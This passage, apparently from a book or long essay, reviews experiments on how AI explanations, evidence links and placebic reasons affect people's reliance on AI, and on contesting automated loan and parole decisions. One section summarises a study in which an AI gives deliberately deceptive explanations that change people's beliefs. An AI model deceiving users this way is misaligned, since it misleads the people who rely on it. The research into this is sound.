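*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) directly tested evidence surfacing. The researchers asked 208 people, recruited online, to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. One was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, a language model had read two documents and predicted whether the claim was true or false. Participants saw its verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes they could click to read the documents on the same page. They had five minutes per claim.

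The experiment had a 3×2×2 design that varied the kind of explanation, whether the system's verdict was right or wrong, and whether its certainty was high or low. Each participant saw one kind of explanation, but a mixture of right and wrong verdicts and of certainty levels. One group read a *verdict explanation*, which used the documents to argue for the verdict. Another read an *uncertainty explanation*, which described how parts of the documents made the system more or less certain. The third group was supposed to have no explanation, but still saw a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty.

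For each claim, participants chose either to use the AI's prediction or to do more research. In an early trial, Warren and colleagues had asked whether the claim was true, but people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question to make participants judge the AI's advice.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | Restated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
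| Followed right advice | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Followed wrong advice | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Decisions in which they reported using the evidence | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Decisions in which they reported using the explanation | 59.5% | 61.4% | 34.4% |

Across all three groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three never opened any. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, compared with 51.8% for the explanation and 41.1% for the verdict. They followed the advice 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong.

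The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often people followed the AI. Warren and colleagues had expected uncertainty explanations to reduce overreliance, and people in that group did follow wrong advice least often. But the study had only enough participants to reliably detect a medium-sized effect, so a difference of a few percentage points in either direction remains possible.

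Participants who had prose explanations were much less likely to open every document, probably because a summary often seemed sufficient. This did no measurable harm in the experiment, and some participants found errors by comparing the explanation with the documents. But a reader who relies on a summary can't notice when it misquotes a document, and Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotation could be very persuasive, especially when the documents are longer.

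Participants reported using the restated verdict in about a third of their decisions and rated its usefulness surprisingly high, at an average of 4.7 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for the verdict explanation. Yet the restated verdict added nothing to what was already on the screen, which makes it close to a placebic explanation. If a lender asked customers to rate its refusal letters, "insufficient credit history" could easily get a respectable score too.

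Warren and colleagues write that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the AI's output successfully. That is plausible, but their experiment can't establish it, because every group could open the documents. Without a group that had no evidence, we can't tell how much access lowered the 35.7% figure. The 67.8% figure is self-reported, though the record of which documents people opened suggests their reports were honest. The AI's advice was wrong on four of the eight claims, so all the results on overreliance come from those four.

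The researchers also hid the sources' names so that participants wouldn't judge the documents by their publishers, and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants complained about the missing names, and some tried to guess how respectable a source was from its formatting or its use of statistics. A reviewer of Carter's file would need the name of the company that reported each missed payment, because that company could confirm whose debt it was.

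People who said they trusted the AI more tended to follow it more often (a correlation of 0.43) and to use the evidence less (−0.29). Warren and colleagues also report that trust and following the AI were negatively correlated within each of the three groups, which is hard to reconcile with the positive overall correlation. The within-group figures appear to be for trust and the use of evidence instead. Either way, people who trust the AI more seem more likely to accept its errors and less likely to check the evidence that would reveal them.

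### Links that few people opened

Sources got much less attention in an earlier experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 Americans eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

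| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of participants' accuracy on Theta's right and wrong answers.

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether its answers were right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When people had both explanations and sources, they agreed with 76.9% of wrong answers, so adding an explanation undid most of that reduction.

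Even with sources, participants did barely better than a coin toss. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which is probably why participants agreed with Theta's unsupported answers more often when those answers were wrong than when they were right. Sources might help more or less on ordinary questions.

Participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The people who clicked may still account for the whole ten-point fall in agreement with wrong answers, if about a third of them changed their minds. Forty-five participants reported giving a different answer from Theta's when the sources contradicted it. But others treated links as a sign of credibility without needing to read them, and 29 reported rejecting answers for lack of sources.

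Warren and colleagues suggest that people opened far more evidence in their experiment because it was on the same page and the explanations referred to it. They also consider whether fact-checking felt more important than answering trivia questions, but point out that only about 7% of people clicked on sources in another experiment, even though it was about health. Easy access is a reasonable explanation, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. Asking people whether to use a prediction or do more research encourages them to check it.

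Kim and colleagues' participants also had unusually good sources. The researchers found that all the sources were real and relevant, and mostly accurate. But in Onweller and colleagues' tests of commercial models, many of the cited pages didn't support the claim. Readers who find nothing useful at such links may soon stop clicking on them.

Participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, which also fits Fok and Weld's theory well, because they could check such an explanation by reading it to the end. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. But the contradictions had arisen by accident in three questions, and something else about those questions may have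 helped participants reject the wrong answers.

### More convincing but no more accurate

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied deliberately misleading explanations in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 people to rate how true 20 statements were. An AI then gave participants honest or deceptive feedback, and they could revise their ratings. Some got only a label of true or false, while others also got an explanation.

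Wrong labels increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more when they came with an explanation than when they appeared alone. Deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. This may be partly because people who already rate a true statement as true have little room to change their minds when an honest explanation agrees with them. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not necessarily protect people from being misled. Participants found explanations less credible when the reasons didn't support the conclusion.

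A loan officer sees only the text that a lender's model produces. A model that has to justify its own mistake will produce much the same kind of text as one instructed to defend a falsehood, even though a lender's software would not normally be designed to deceive anyone.

An experiment by Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) is closer to lending because participants judged people from tables of facts. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. All saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and the others also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. They learned the correct answer after each case.

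The researchers had predicted that persuasive explanations would make people less accurate, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups. Explanations did make people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Both findings can be true because the extra errors partly offset the extra correct answers. If people follow such an AI in ten extra cases out of 200, whether or not it is right, they get about seven more answers right and three more wrong. That raises their accuracy by only two percentage points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Further analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, but Marusich and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

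The explanations couldn't have helped much with checking, since they were based on facts participants could already see in the table. A narrative can still help people understand a model. Marusich and colleagues describe work by Martens and colleagues (2025), who turned SHAP and counterfactual explanations into stories. At least 90% of the time, people found the stories more convincing than the original explanations. The SHAP-based stories also greatly improved people's understanding of the model's reasoning, but didn't affect whether they agreed with its decisions.

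Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. According to Marusich and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a language model's explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to a wrong answer raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7, while their accuracy fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. Adding sources without an explanation raised confidence almost as much, but accuracy rose too.

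*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience which AI systems to trust. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI that was consistently right, consistently wrong or mixed. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the consistently right AI 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong AI persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the consistently right one.

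This is a problem for lending, where feedback is slow and one-sided. A loan officer may learn after a year or two that a borrower has defaulted, but she never learns whether someone she refused would have repaid. If refusals like Carter's are mistakes, the lender can't tell from its results. Feedback isn't always enough, either. Marusich and colleagues' participants got it after every case, and explanations still made them follow wrong predictions more often.

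### Explaining an AI's bias in parole decisions

Some findings are more favourable to explanations. In the five successes on Fok and Weld's list, people and AI together did better than either alone. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which prose explanations helped ordinary people detect untrustworthy news articles about as accurately as professional journalists.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report that an explanation can make people's decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, 48 Americans with no special expertise decided whether to grant parole. The researchers based the candidates' profiles on COMPAS records from Broward County, but altered them so that neither race nor sex was connected to criminal history or reoffending.

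Every participant made decisions without help, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Daish and colleagues measured the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy on black candidates and on white candidates. They did the same for male and female candidates.

| | Without help | With a recommendation | With a recommendation and chart |
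|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |

The gaps shrank considerably, and most other fairness measures improved. The chart didn't significantly reduce how often participants followed the AI, and they found the version with the chart harder to use.

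The number of decisions could explain most or all of the improvement. A participant making eight decisions sees four black and four white candidates, so a single extra mistake about one group produces a gap of 25 points. With more decisions, these chance differences tend to shrink. An unbiased participant with a 60% chance of being right about each candidate would have average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions, close to the gaps that the researchers found. This suggests that the unequal numbers of decisions mattered, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that they would not.

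Decisions to deny parole also seemed to become more accurate. The average share of denials involving people who later reoffended rose from 45% without help to 53% with recommendations and 63% with charts. But half the candidates reoffended, and participants without help were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of their combined denials must have been correct. The 45% is an average of each participant's percentage, which can vary widely when someone denies parole to only two or three people.

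The charts are also unlikely to have helped in the way Daish and colleagues intended, because they generated the charts from random numbers and the AI's recommendations were right only half the time. They say they don't know why participants became fairer. Warning reviewers about a known bias is still worth testing, with a real model and the same number of decisions in each condition.

### Showing the evidence for and against

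In most of these experiments, the AI recommends an answer and the person decides whether to accept it. Tim Miller proposed an alternative, *evaluative AI*, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system shows the evidence for and against each option without recommending one, and the person makes the decision.

With a system like this, Carter's loan officer would start from the evidence instead of an estimate of 0.58 and a suggested refusal. She might see a steady income and several years of repaid debts on one side and two missed payments on the other, each with its source. She would have to weigh them herself, and might look more closely at the missed payments because so much depended on them. Fok and Weld think this approach could stop people from fixing on the first answer they see. It resembles their suggestion of showing the shortest path to all three exits.

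There is little direct evidence for the proposal. Warren and colleagues cite it as a theoretical framework and note that few researchers have studied the role of evidence experimentally. Their own experiment doesn't test it, because participants saw the AI's verdict along with the documents. In their early trial, people who had to judge the claim themselves concentrated on the evidence, which is a small hint in the proposal's favour, but only three people took part in that version.

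The evidence is better for a related method, *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they rely on the AI, for example by asking for their own answer first. According to Danry and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this significantly reduced overreliance in decisions about healthy food. But participants found it more demanding and might not choose to use such a system. Evaluative AI would probably have the same problem. A lender that automated its decisions to save time may not want its officers to weigh every application from the beginning.

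Somebody also has to choose which evidence to show. Zhou and Joachims's program could find true statements on both sides for most defendants. A reader shown both would learn very little about the defendant, even though the display would look balanced. Miller's approach is more promising when the evidence consists of facts about the particular person, which someone can confirm or correct.

### From crowdworkers to loan officers

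Most participants in these experiments were crowdworkers, who complete short online tasks for small payments. Warren and colleagues paid theirs £4.50 for about half an hour's work. Fact-checkers, judges and loan officers might behave differently, and it isn't obvious whether they would do better or worse.

Expertise should make checking easier. Fok and Weld point out that people can verify an answer only if they know enough to recognise a correct one. An experienced loan officer may know that credit files often mix up people with the same name, and that a date of birth will tell them apart. A crowdworker would have to work this out. But the officer may also have 40 files to review in a morning, a manager who asks why she keeps overruling the model, and months of getting used to a system that is nearly always right. Crowdworkers face none of these conditions.

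The error rate is another important difference. Warren and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Daish and colleagues all made the AI wrong about half the time. This gives researchers plenty of errors to study, but it may make participants unusually suspicious.

Suppose that reviewers behaved like Warren and colleagues' participants but used a system that was right 95% of the time. Out of 100 outputs, they would send back about three of the five wrong ones and about 25 of the 95 right ones. A lender would have to look again at about 28 cases to catch three mistakes. In the experiment, choosing to do more research had no downside for participants. At work, rechecking the 25 right outputs would take up someone's time, and reviewers might soon start accepting more of the system's answers, including the wrong ones.

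Crowdworkers, unlike professionals, also have no responsibility for the consequences of their decisions, none of which denied anyone a loan or kept anyone in prison. That might make them careless, although the participants who opened every document in Warren and colleagues' study don't seem to have been. Professionals have more reason to take care, but they may also have a reason to agree with the system, since a mistake is easier to defend if the software recommended it.

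## Experiments and interviews with people affected by decisions

Joan Carter has more reason than any loan officer to look for a mistake in her file, but she may not look if the refusal letter satisfies her. Researchers have tested whether people accept reasons as uninformative as "insufficient credit history" and studied what people would want instead. Very few participants had themselves received the decision they were asked about. Most judged decisions about strangers or tried invented software, so the evidence about people in Carter's position is mostly indirect.

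### Cutting in at the photocopier

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes a still-cited experiment on empty reasons. In a university library in New York, an experimenter approached 120 people just before they paid to use the copier and asked to go first, with either 5 or 20 pages. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty, "placebic" one ("because I have to make copies"), which is true of everyone who wants to use a copier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person and large if the experimenter had more.

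| | Request only | "Because I have to make copies" | "Because I'm in a rush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to a small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Agreed to a large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but for large ones it worked no better than giving no reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond out of habit when a request takes little effort, and start to think about it when it takes more.

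Later writers often leave out the results for large favours. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), criticises a business book for claiming that a meaningless reason persuaded people as much as a valid one. Across both sizes of favour, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given a meaningless one and 62.5% when given a valid one.

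The result for small favours also depends on very few people, since only five more agreed when given the empty reason than when given no reason. By an exact test, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time if the empty reason had no effect. According to the blog post, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points more for small favours than for large ones, but the standard error of this estimate is 19 points, so this difference could also be due to chance.

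Folkes ran a partial replication, published as *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). People at copiers agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter said "because I feel really sick", which suggests that they were listening to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result, although Folkes had not used exactly the same conditions and wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

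This is weak evidence that an empty reason would satisfy Carter. Losing a loan is more like the large favour, where the empty reason had no effect. The people in the library were also deciding whether to grant a stranger's request, while Carter has to decide whether to dispute something that has already happened to her.

### An app that recommends salad

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same three conditions with software. They gave 30 Germans with a background in IT a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to choose a day's meals for an imaginary mother. She wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended salad for lunch.

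Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic explanations, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten were told that the algorithm used the details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and they also saw its level of certainty for each recommendation.

| | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
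|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Strongly agreed that they trusted it | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Thought the scope and content of the explanations were right | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The placebic and real explanations got similar ratings, but groups of ten are too small to show that they work equally well. If four people in ten choose the salad, the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%. More people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm when they got real explanations than when they got placebic ones. Eiband and colleagues recognise the problem of small groups and describe the answers without testing them for significance.

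The placebic version also combined its empty reason with a promise that people would get the best result by following the recommendation "since it was calculated by the algorithm". All four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have acted on that promise.

Eiband and colleagues suggest that future experiments should compare real explanations with both placebic explanations and no explanation. The placebic comparison is useful because part of any improvement over no explanation may come simply from showing people an explanation, whatever it says.

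### Made-up reasons for Eurovision results

A longer, more fluent explanation might be more persuasive than a placebic one. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested what they call *bogus explanations*, which sound plausible but are unrelated to how the system reached its answer.

Eighty people guessed whether each of ten old songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. They then saw predictions from a fictitious AI named ABBA-cadabra and could change their guesses. A program generated the predictions from each person's own guesses and made half of them wrong. Forty participants also read explanations by ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to treat a randomly chosen line of the lyrics as the main reason for the prediction.

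When ABBA-cadabra contradicted a participant's guess, people in both groups switched to its answer only 8% of the time on average. Ten of the 40 people without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven of the 40 with them. Yet people with explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for the others.

These differences were not statistically significant, and only 31 of the 80 participants filled in the trust questionnaire. Those 31 may have felt differently about the system from the rest. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to treat stated trust as a measure of what people will do.

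Twenty-three people also commented on how plausible the explanations were, and only two called them implausible. Some explanations mentioned things the AI could not have known from the data it supposedly used, such as the singer's emotive delivery, but nobody pointed this out. One person noticed that the explanations were each plausible but contradicted one another. Carter has only her own letter, so she couldn't make that comparison.

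Experiments this small can reliably detect only very large effects. With ten people in each group, a difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected, which would put the average person in one group above roughly 90% of the other. With 15 in each group, it must still be about one standard deviation. Eiband and colleagues' results make it plausible that people can be content with an empty explanation, but we can't tell from either experiment how often this happens or whether it would happen with a refused loan.

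### True details that hide the reason

An explanation can also mislead people even when nothing in it is empty or false. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, this rule was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

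Eighty-three participants each looked at eight candidates and judged whether they would pass. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and information about who had built the model. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. The information was correct, but none of it revealed how the model worked.

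The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two. They also wrongly followed it more often (89.3% compared with 75.3%) and trusted it more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the groups with more information, and nobody in any group worked out the rule.

The profiles of similar candidates show how a true detail can hide discrimination. Correll and colleagues displayed these candidates' real exam results rather than what the model would have predicted for them, so a reader might see a Black man who had passed and never learn that the model would have failed him. The charts also misled people by implying that the model had used all the scores shown.

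Accuracy statistics alone did not noticeably increase agreement, which rose only when people also saw details about the individual candidate. Similarly, a letter to Carter could include her income, her scores and a comparison with other customers but still leave out the reason for the refusal. These details would make the letter look less generic without making the refusal easier to challenge.

With about 28 people in each group, this experiment could detect moderately large differences, and the effect on agreement is fairly convincing. The effect on perceived fairness is less clear, because Correll and colleagues asked four questions about fairness and only the one about race showed a significant difference between groups. The first group rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while the other two groups both rated it at 4.8.

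The third group got several additions at once, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. No group saw a useful detail, such as a chart showing that the model relied only on race and gender, so the experiment gives no reason to think that shorter explanations are better in general. The participants were also judging strangers, and a Black man whom the model had failed might have been much more suspicious.

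### Feeling informed about a refused loan

*There Is Not Enough Information* (Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski, 2022) reports an experiment closer to Carter's case, which asked people about a refused loan application. It measured *informational fairness*, or whether people think they have received adequate information about a decision and how it was made. People can rate this highly and still think the decision was wrong.

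The researchers trained a model on a public dataset of home loan applications and selected applicants it refused. Participants read one of four descriptions, each adding something to the one before. They rated informational fairness and the system's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and the researchers analysed 397 responses.

| What participants saw | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Had enough information |
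|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the company had refused the loan | 2.71 | 3.01 | 21% |
| Also the factors considered and the applicant's values | 2.93 | 3.10 | 54% |
| Also a ranking of the factors by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 63% |
| Also three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 78% |

Both ratings rose with each addition. Schoeffer and colleagues estimated that each extra level of information went with a rise of 0.37 in informational fairness, and each point of informational fairness went with a rise of 0.78 in trust. The indirect effect of information on trust was therefore about 0.29 (0.37 × 0.78). A small direct effect of −0.09 reduced the total to about 0.20.

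The negative part may be a good sign. Participants who saw the list of factors learned that the system considered gender and marital status, and some objected. Schoeffer and colleagues suspect that this limited their trust. Learning that gender was the least important factor reassured many of them. The 0.78 figure needs more caution because it compares two sets of ratings by the same people, and someone who likes a system may rate it highly on everything.

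Participants in this experiment could not have discovered an error in the file, because they knew only what the researchers told them about the applicant. None of the themes Schoeffer and colleagues found in the comments concerns whether the recorded facts were accurate. Carter, however, could recognize a wrong count of missed payments, because she knows how many she has missed.

Carter would benefit most from the list of factors with her own values, because it could show "missed payments: 2". The ranking might tell her how much that line mattered, but counterfactuals about her income wouldn't reveal the error. In the experiment, however, adding the factors and values raised ratings of informational fairness by only 0.22, which was not statistically significant. The ranking added another 0.37 and the counterfactuals 0.38, and both increases were significant. A lender that designed its letters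 to get high ratings might therefore concentrate on the ranking and counterfactuals, which would help Carter less than the list of factors and values.

The pattern is somewhat different in the last column of the table, where the share of people with enough information rose most when they saw the factors and values. However, Schoeffer and colleagues counted anyone who didn't answer the question about missing information as satisfied, and some of those people may just have wanted to finish the survey.

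Perceived fairness can also fall for good reasons. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues, who found that some people thought an algorithm less fair once they understood it, because it was based on a different concept of fairness from their own. They also cite a study of automated job interviews by Langer and colleagues (a different Langer from the photocopier experiment), which suggested that it might make sense to withhold some information from applicants to avoid negative reactions. An organisation that wants to seem fair may therefore have a reason to withhold the details a rejected applicant could object to.

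Schoeffer and colleagues propose comparing a trustworthy system with an untrustworthy one. Ideally, more information about the untrustworthy system would make people feel better informed but trust it less. Correll and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing the untrustworthy case, and people who saw more about the discriminatory model trusted it more. But Correll and colleagues deliberately left out the information that would have exposed the model as discriminatory. Schoeffer and colleagues' ranking of factors would have put race and gender at the top, and participants might then have trusted the model much less.

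### What people say they want

Other things besides explanations might make a procedure seem fair. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research that found that the ability to contest decisions contributed to people's sense that the procedure was fair, but found no evidence that human oversight did. Oversight may still have an effect. Higher fairness ratings also don't show that appeals work, since the option to appeal could make a procedure seem fairer even if the organisation rejected every appeal.

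*Conceptualising Contestability* describes Myers West's survey of 519 social media users about how platforms remove posts and handle complaints. Many of the 230 who had appealed reported difficulties. Platforms often gave no instructions on how to start an appeal, and some had no review process at all. Some users complained that they never received a reply or a resolution. A better explanation of why a post broke the rules would have been of limited use to these users.

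For their own research in the same paper, Lyons, Velloso and Miller studied submissions to the Australian government, which had asked in 2019 for comments on a proposed ethics framework for AI. One of the framework's eight principles was that people must have an efficient way to challenge an algorithm's use or output when it affects them. Lyons read all 116 published submissions, and the researchers analysed the 65 that mentioned contesting decisions or related ideas, such as appeals and compensation. The contributors of those 65 included government bodies, companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, academics and community groups.

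Many submitters wanted the right to contest to be enforceable by law, since otherwise organisations could choose whether to respect it. Many also wanted redress, which could be a new decision, compensation, or a reversal of the original decision's effects. They stressed that the process should be clear and affordable, with help for people who lacked the money, time or education to use it. Most imagined something like existing complaints procedures and courts.

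They disagreed, or saw difficulties, on several practical questions:

| Question | Suggestions | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| What can people contest? | The system's design and training data, and the role of any human decision-maker, as well as the output | Individuals can rarely see these things |
| Who can contest? | Groups bringing class actions, or lawyers and other organisations acting for someone | Not everyone affected can afford to go to court |
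| Who reviews the decision? | The organisation itself, a regulator, an ombudsman or a court | Internal review may burden small firms, and courts are slow and expensive |
| Must the reviewer be human? | Yes, and one submission wanted every final decision to be made by a person | Human reviewers get tired and may be biased or inconsistent |

Human oversight did not make procedures seem fairer, yet those who made submissions wanted human review. These findings may be compatible, because oversight can mean that someone monitors the system in general, while those who made submissions wanted someone to reconsider a particular case. People may also ask for a human reviewer because appeals have always worked that way, and might care less about having one if another kind of review corrected their case.

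Many submissions called for explanations, but few described what these should contain. Microsoft suggested that different people would need different explanations. In Schoeffer and colleagues' study, some participants who had seen the factors, their values, the ranking and the counterfactuals still wanted to know the threshold for approval. Others asked whether a factor counted for or against the applicant, and one could not tell whether being married was good or bad.

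These requests are worth taking seriously, but people can't always tell what information is missing. In Correll and colleagues' first group, eight of the 28 participants said they lacked important information. Seeing more irrelevant detail made participants in other groups less likely to say this, even though the detail contained nothing about how the model worked.

The submissions to the consultation also came mainly from academics and businesses. As Lyons, Velloso and Miller acknowledge, they don't represent the general public, and the communities that automated decisions harm most may want something else. Some of the companies that responded are likely to make such decisions themselves. National Australia Bank, for instance, argued that the same rules on accountability and liability should apply to decisions by AI and by people. It also warned that human review could introduce bias and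 make outcomes inconsistent.

A few submissions questioned how much contestability can achieve. An AI forum at the accounting firm KPMG argued that the burden shouldn't fall only on victims, and that organisations should look for harm themselves. Other submissions pointed out that discrimination is hard to see from a single case, and also recommended audits and independent oversight. Even with eight cases to compare, participants in Correll and colleagues' study didn't identify the rule.

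### Explaining the choices behind a system

People want to contest some decisions that developers made long before anyone applied for a loan. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) argue that explanations should cover these decisions too, and call such explanations *process-centric*.

Developers decide what the model should predict, which data to collect, which records to leave out and whether to use a model that is hard to interpret. Yurrita and colleagues point out that organisations often present the resulting system as objective, even though people with different values or interests might have chosen differently. A process-centric explanation describes these choices, the reasons for them and the harm they might cause.

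Developers can already document their work with *datasheets*, which describe how a set of training data was collected, and *model cards*, which describe a trained model. Yurrita and colleagues say these documents are for people who create or use datasets and models, whereas a process-centric explanation is for decision subjects or their lawyers. For example, if a lender had left a group of people out of its training data, the explanation should include the reason. A refused applicant from that group could then argue that the model was unsuitable for judging her.

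They also argue that researchers should study explanations together with the ability to contest decisions. They draw on work by Thibaut and Walker, who considered having a voice an important part of a fair procedure. An explanation doesn't give people a voice if they have no way to reply.

Some evidence suggests that people want to know why a system was designed the way it was. When Schoeffer and colleagues showed participants the factors in the loan decision, 23% asked why the system considered those factors or left others out. Answers to such questions could help with a complaint about the lender's policy. Kyle Behm, the applicant who scored badly on personality tests, might have wanted to know why the employer thought the tests were relevant to the job.

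A process-centric explanation could also help Carter, although less directly. Suppose her lender disclosed that it buys payment records from a company that matches people by name alone, because a stricter method would leave too many applicants without a record. Although this statement would be generic, Carter would learn from it that mix-ups were possible and have a reason to ask for her file and check it for another person's records.

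Organisations may be reluctant to write anything so candid. Yurrita and colleagues note that developers need training and suitable tools to recognise the effects of their choices, and incentives from their employers to spend time on it. If a company asks for the reasons only after someone complains, its staff may rationalise a choice that nobody thought much about at the time.

Yurrita and colleagues present a proposal without an experiment, and say that researchers still need to work out how to test whether such explanations help people contest decisions. Asking people whether they feel better informed would not be enough. Correll and colleagues, for example, told their participants that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the discriminatory model. This is also information about the process, but they included it because it sounds impressive.

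## Systems built to record and show the evidence behind a decision

A company that writes down its choices as it makes them doesn't have to reconstruct them after a complaint. Researchers have also designed ways to record individual decisions as they are made, but have tested most of these methods only on invented cases.

### Why later is too late

Suppose Joan Carter complains three months after her refusal, and her lender has kept only the letter. The lender can ask the credit bureau for her file, but the bureau will send the current version, which may no longer include the namesake's entry or may include new information. The lender may also have replaced its model and changed its threshold. The loan officer has handled hundreds of applications since and probably doesn't remember hers. Running the application again would show what the lender would decide now, but not why it refused her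 in March.

Any account staff wrote now could be a rationalisation. American courts have a rule about this for government agencies. According to Brandes, the Supreme Court held in 1943 that courts must judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency relied on, as shown in its record. In 2020 the Court confirmed that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not add new ones. The rule doesn't bind private companies such as Carter's lender.

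### What to record at each stage

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose a method for deciding what evidence to keep. They base it on English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A court reviewing such a decision usually asks whether the process was proper, not whether the outcome was right. Among other things, the decision-maker must have considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant and not relied on false information. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a court could check most of this for an automated decision without an explanation of how the model works.

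They call a decision process *reviewable* if an organisation keeps the records needed to check it in this way, and they divide the process into four stages. The last column of the table gives invented examples.

| Stage | What to record | An entry that could matter to Carter |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, assessments of its risks, and contracts with suppliers | The contract allows the credit bureau to match people by name alone |
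| Model building | Where the training data came from, how developers prepared it, which models they tried, and how they tested for accuracy and fairness | Developers never tested how the model handles mixed-up files |
| Decision-making | The inputs and output in each case, the versions and times, what staff saw and did, and what happened next | The model received two missed payments and returned 0.58 |
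| Investigation | Audits and their findings, any changes that followed, and who received which records | An audit found other mixed-up files a year earlier |

Other accounts of how organisations build and use models tend to leave out the first and last stages. In Carter's case, those stages could show why such mix-ups happen and whether the lender already knew about them, which no explanation of the model would reveal.

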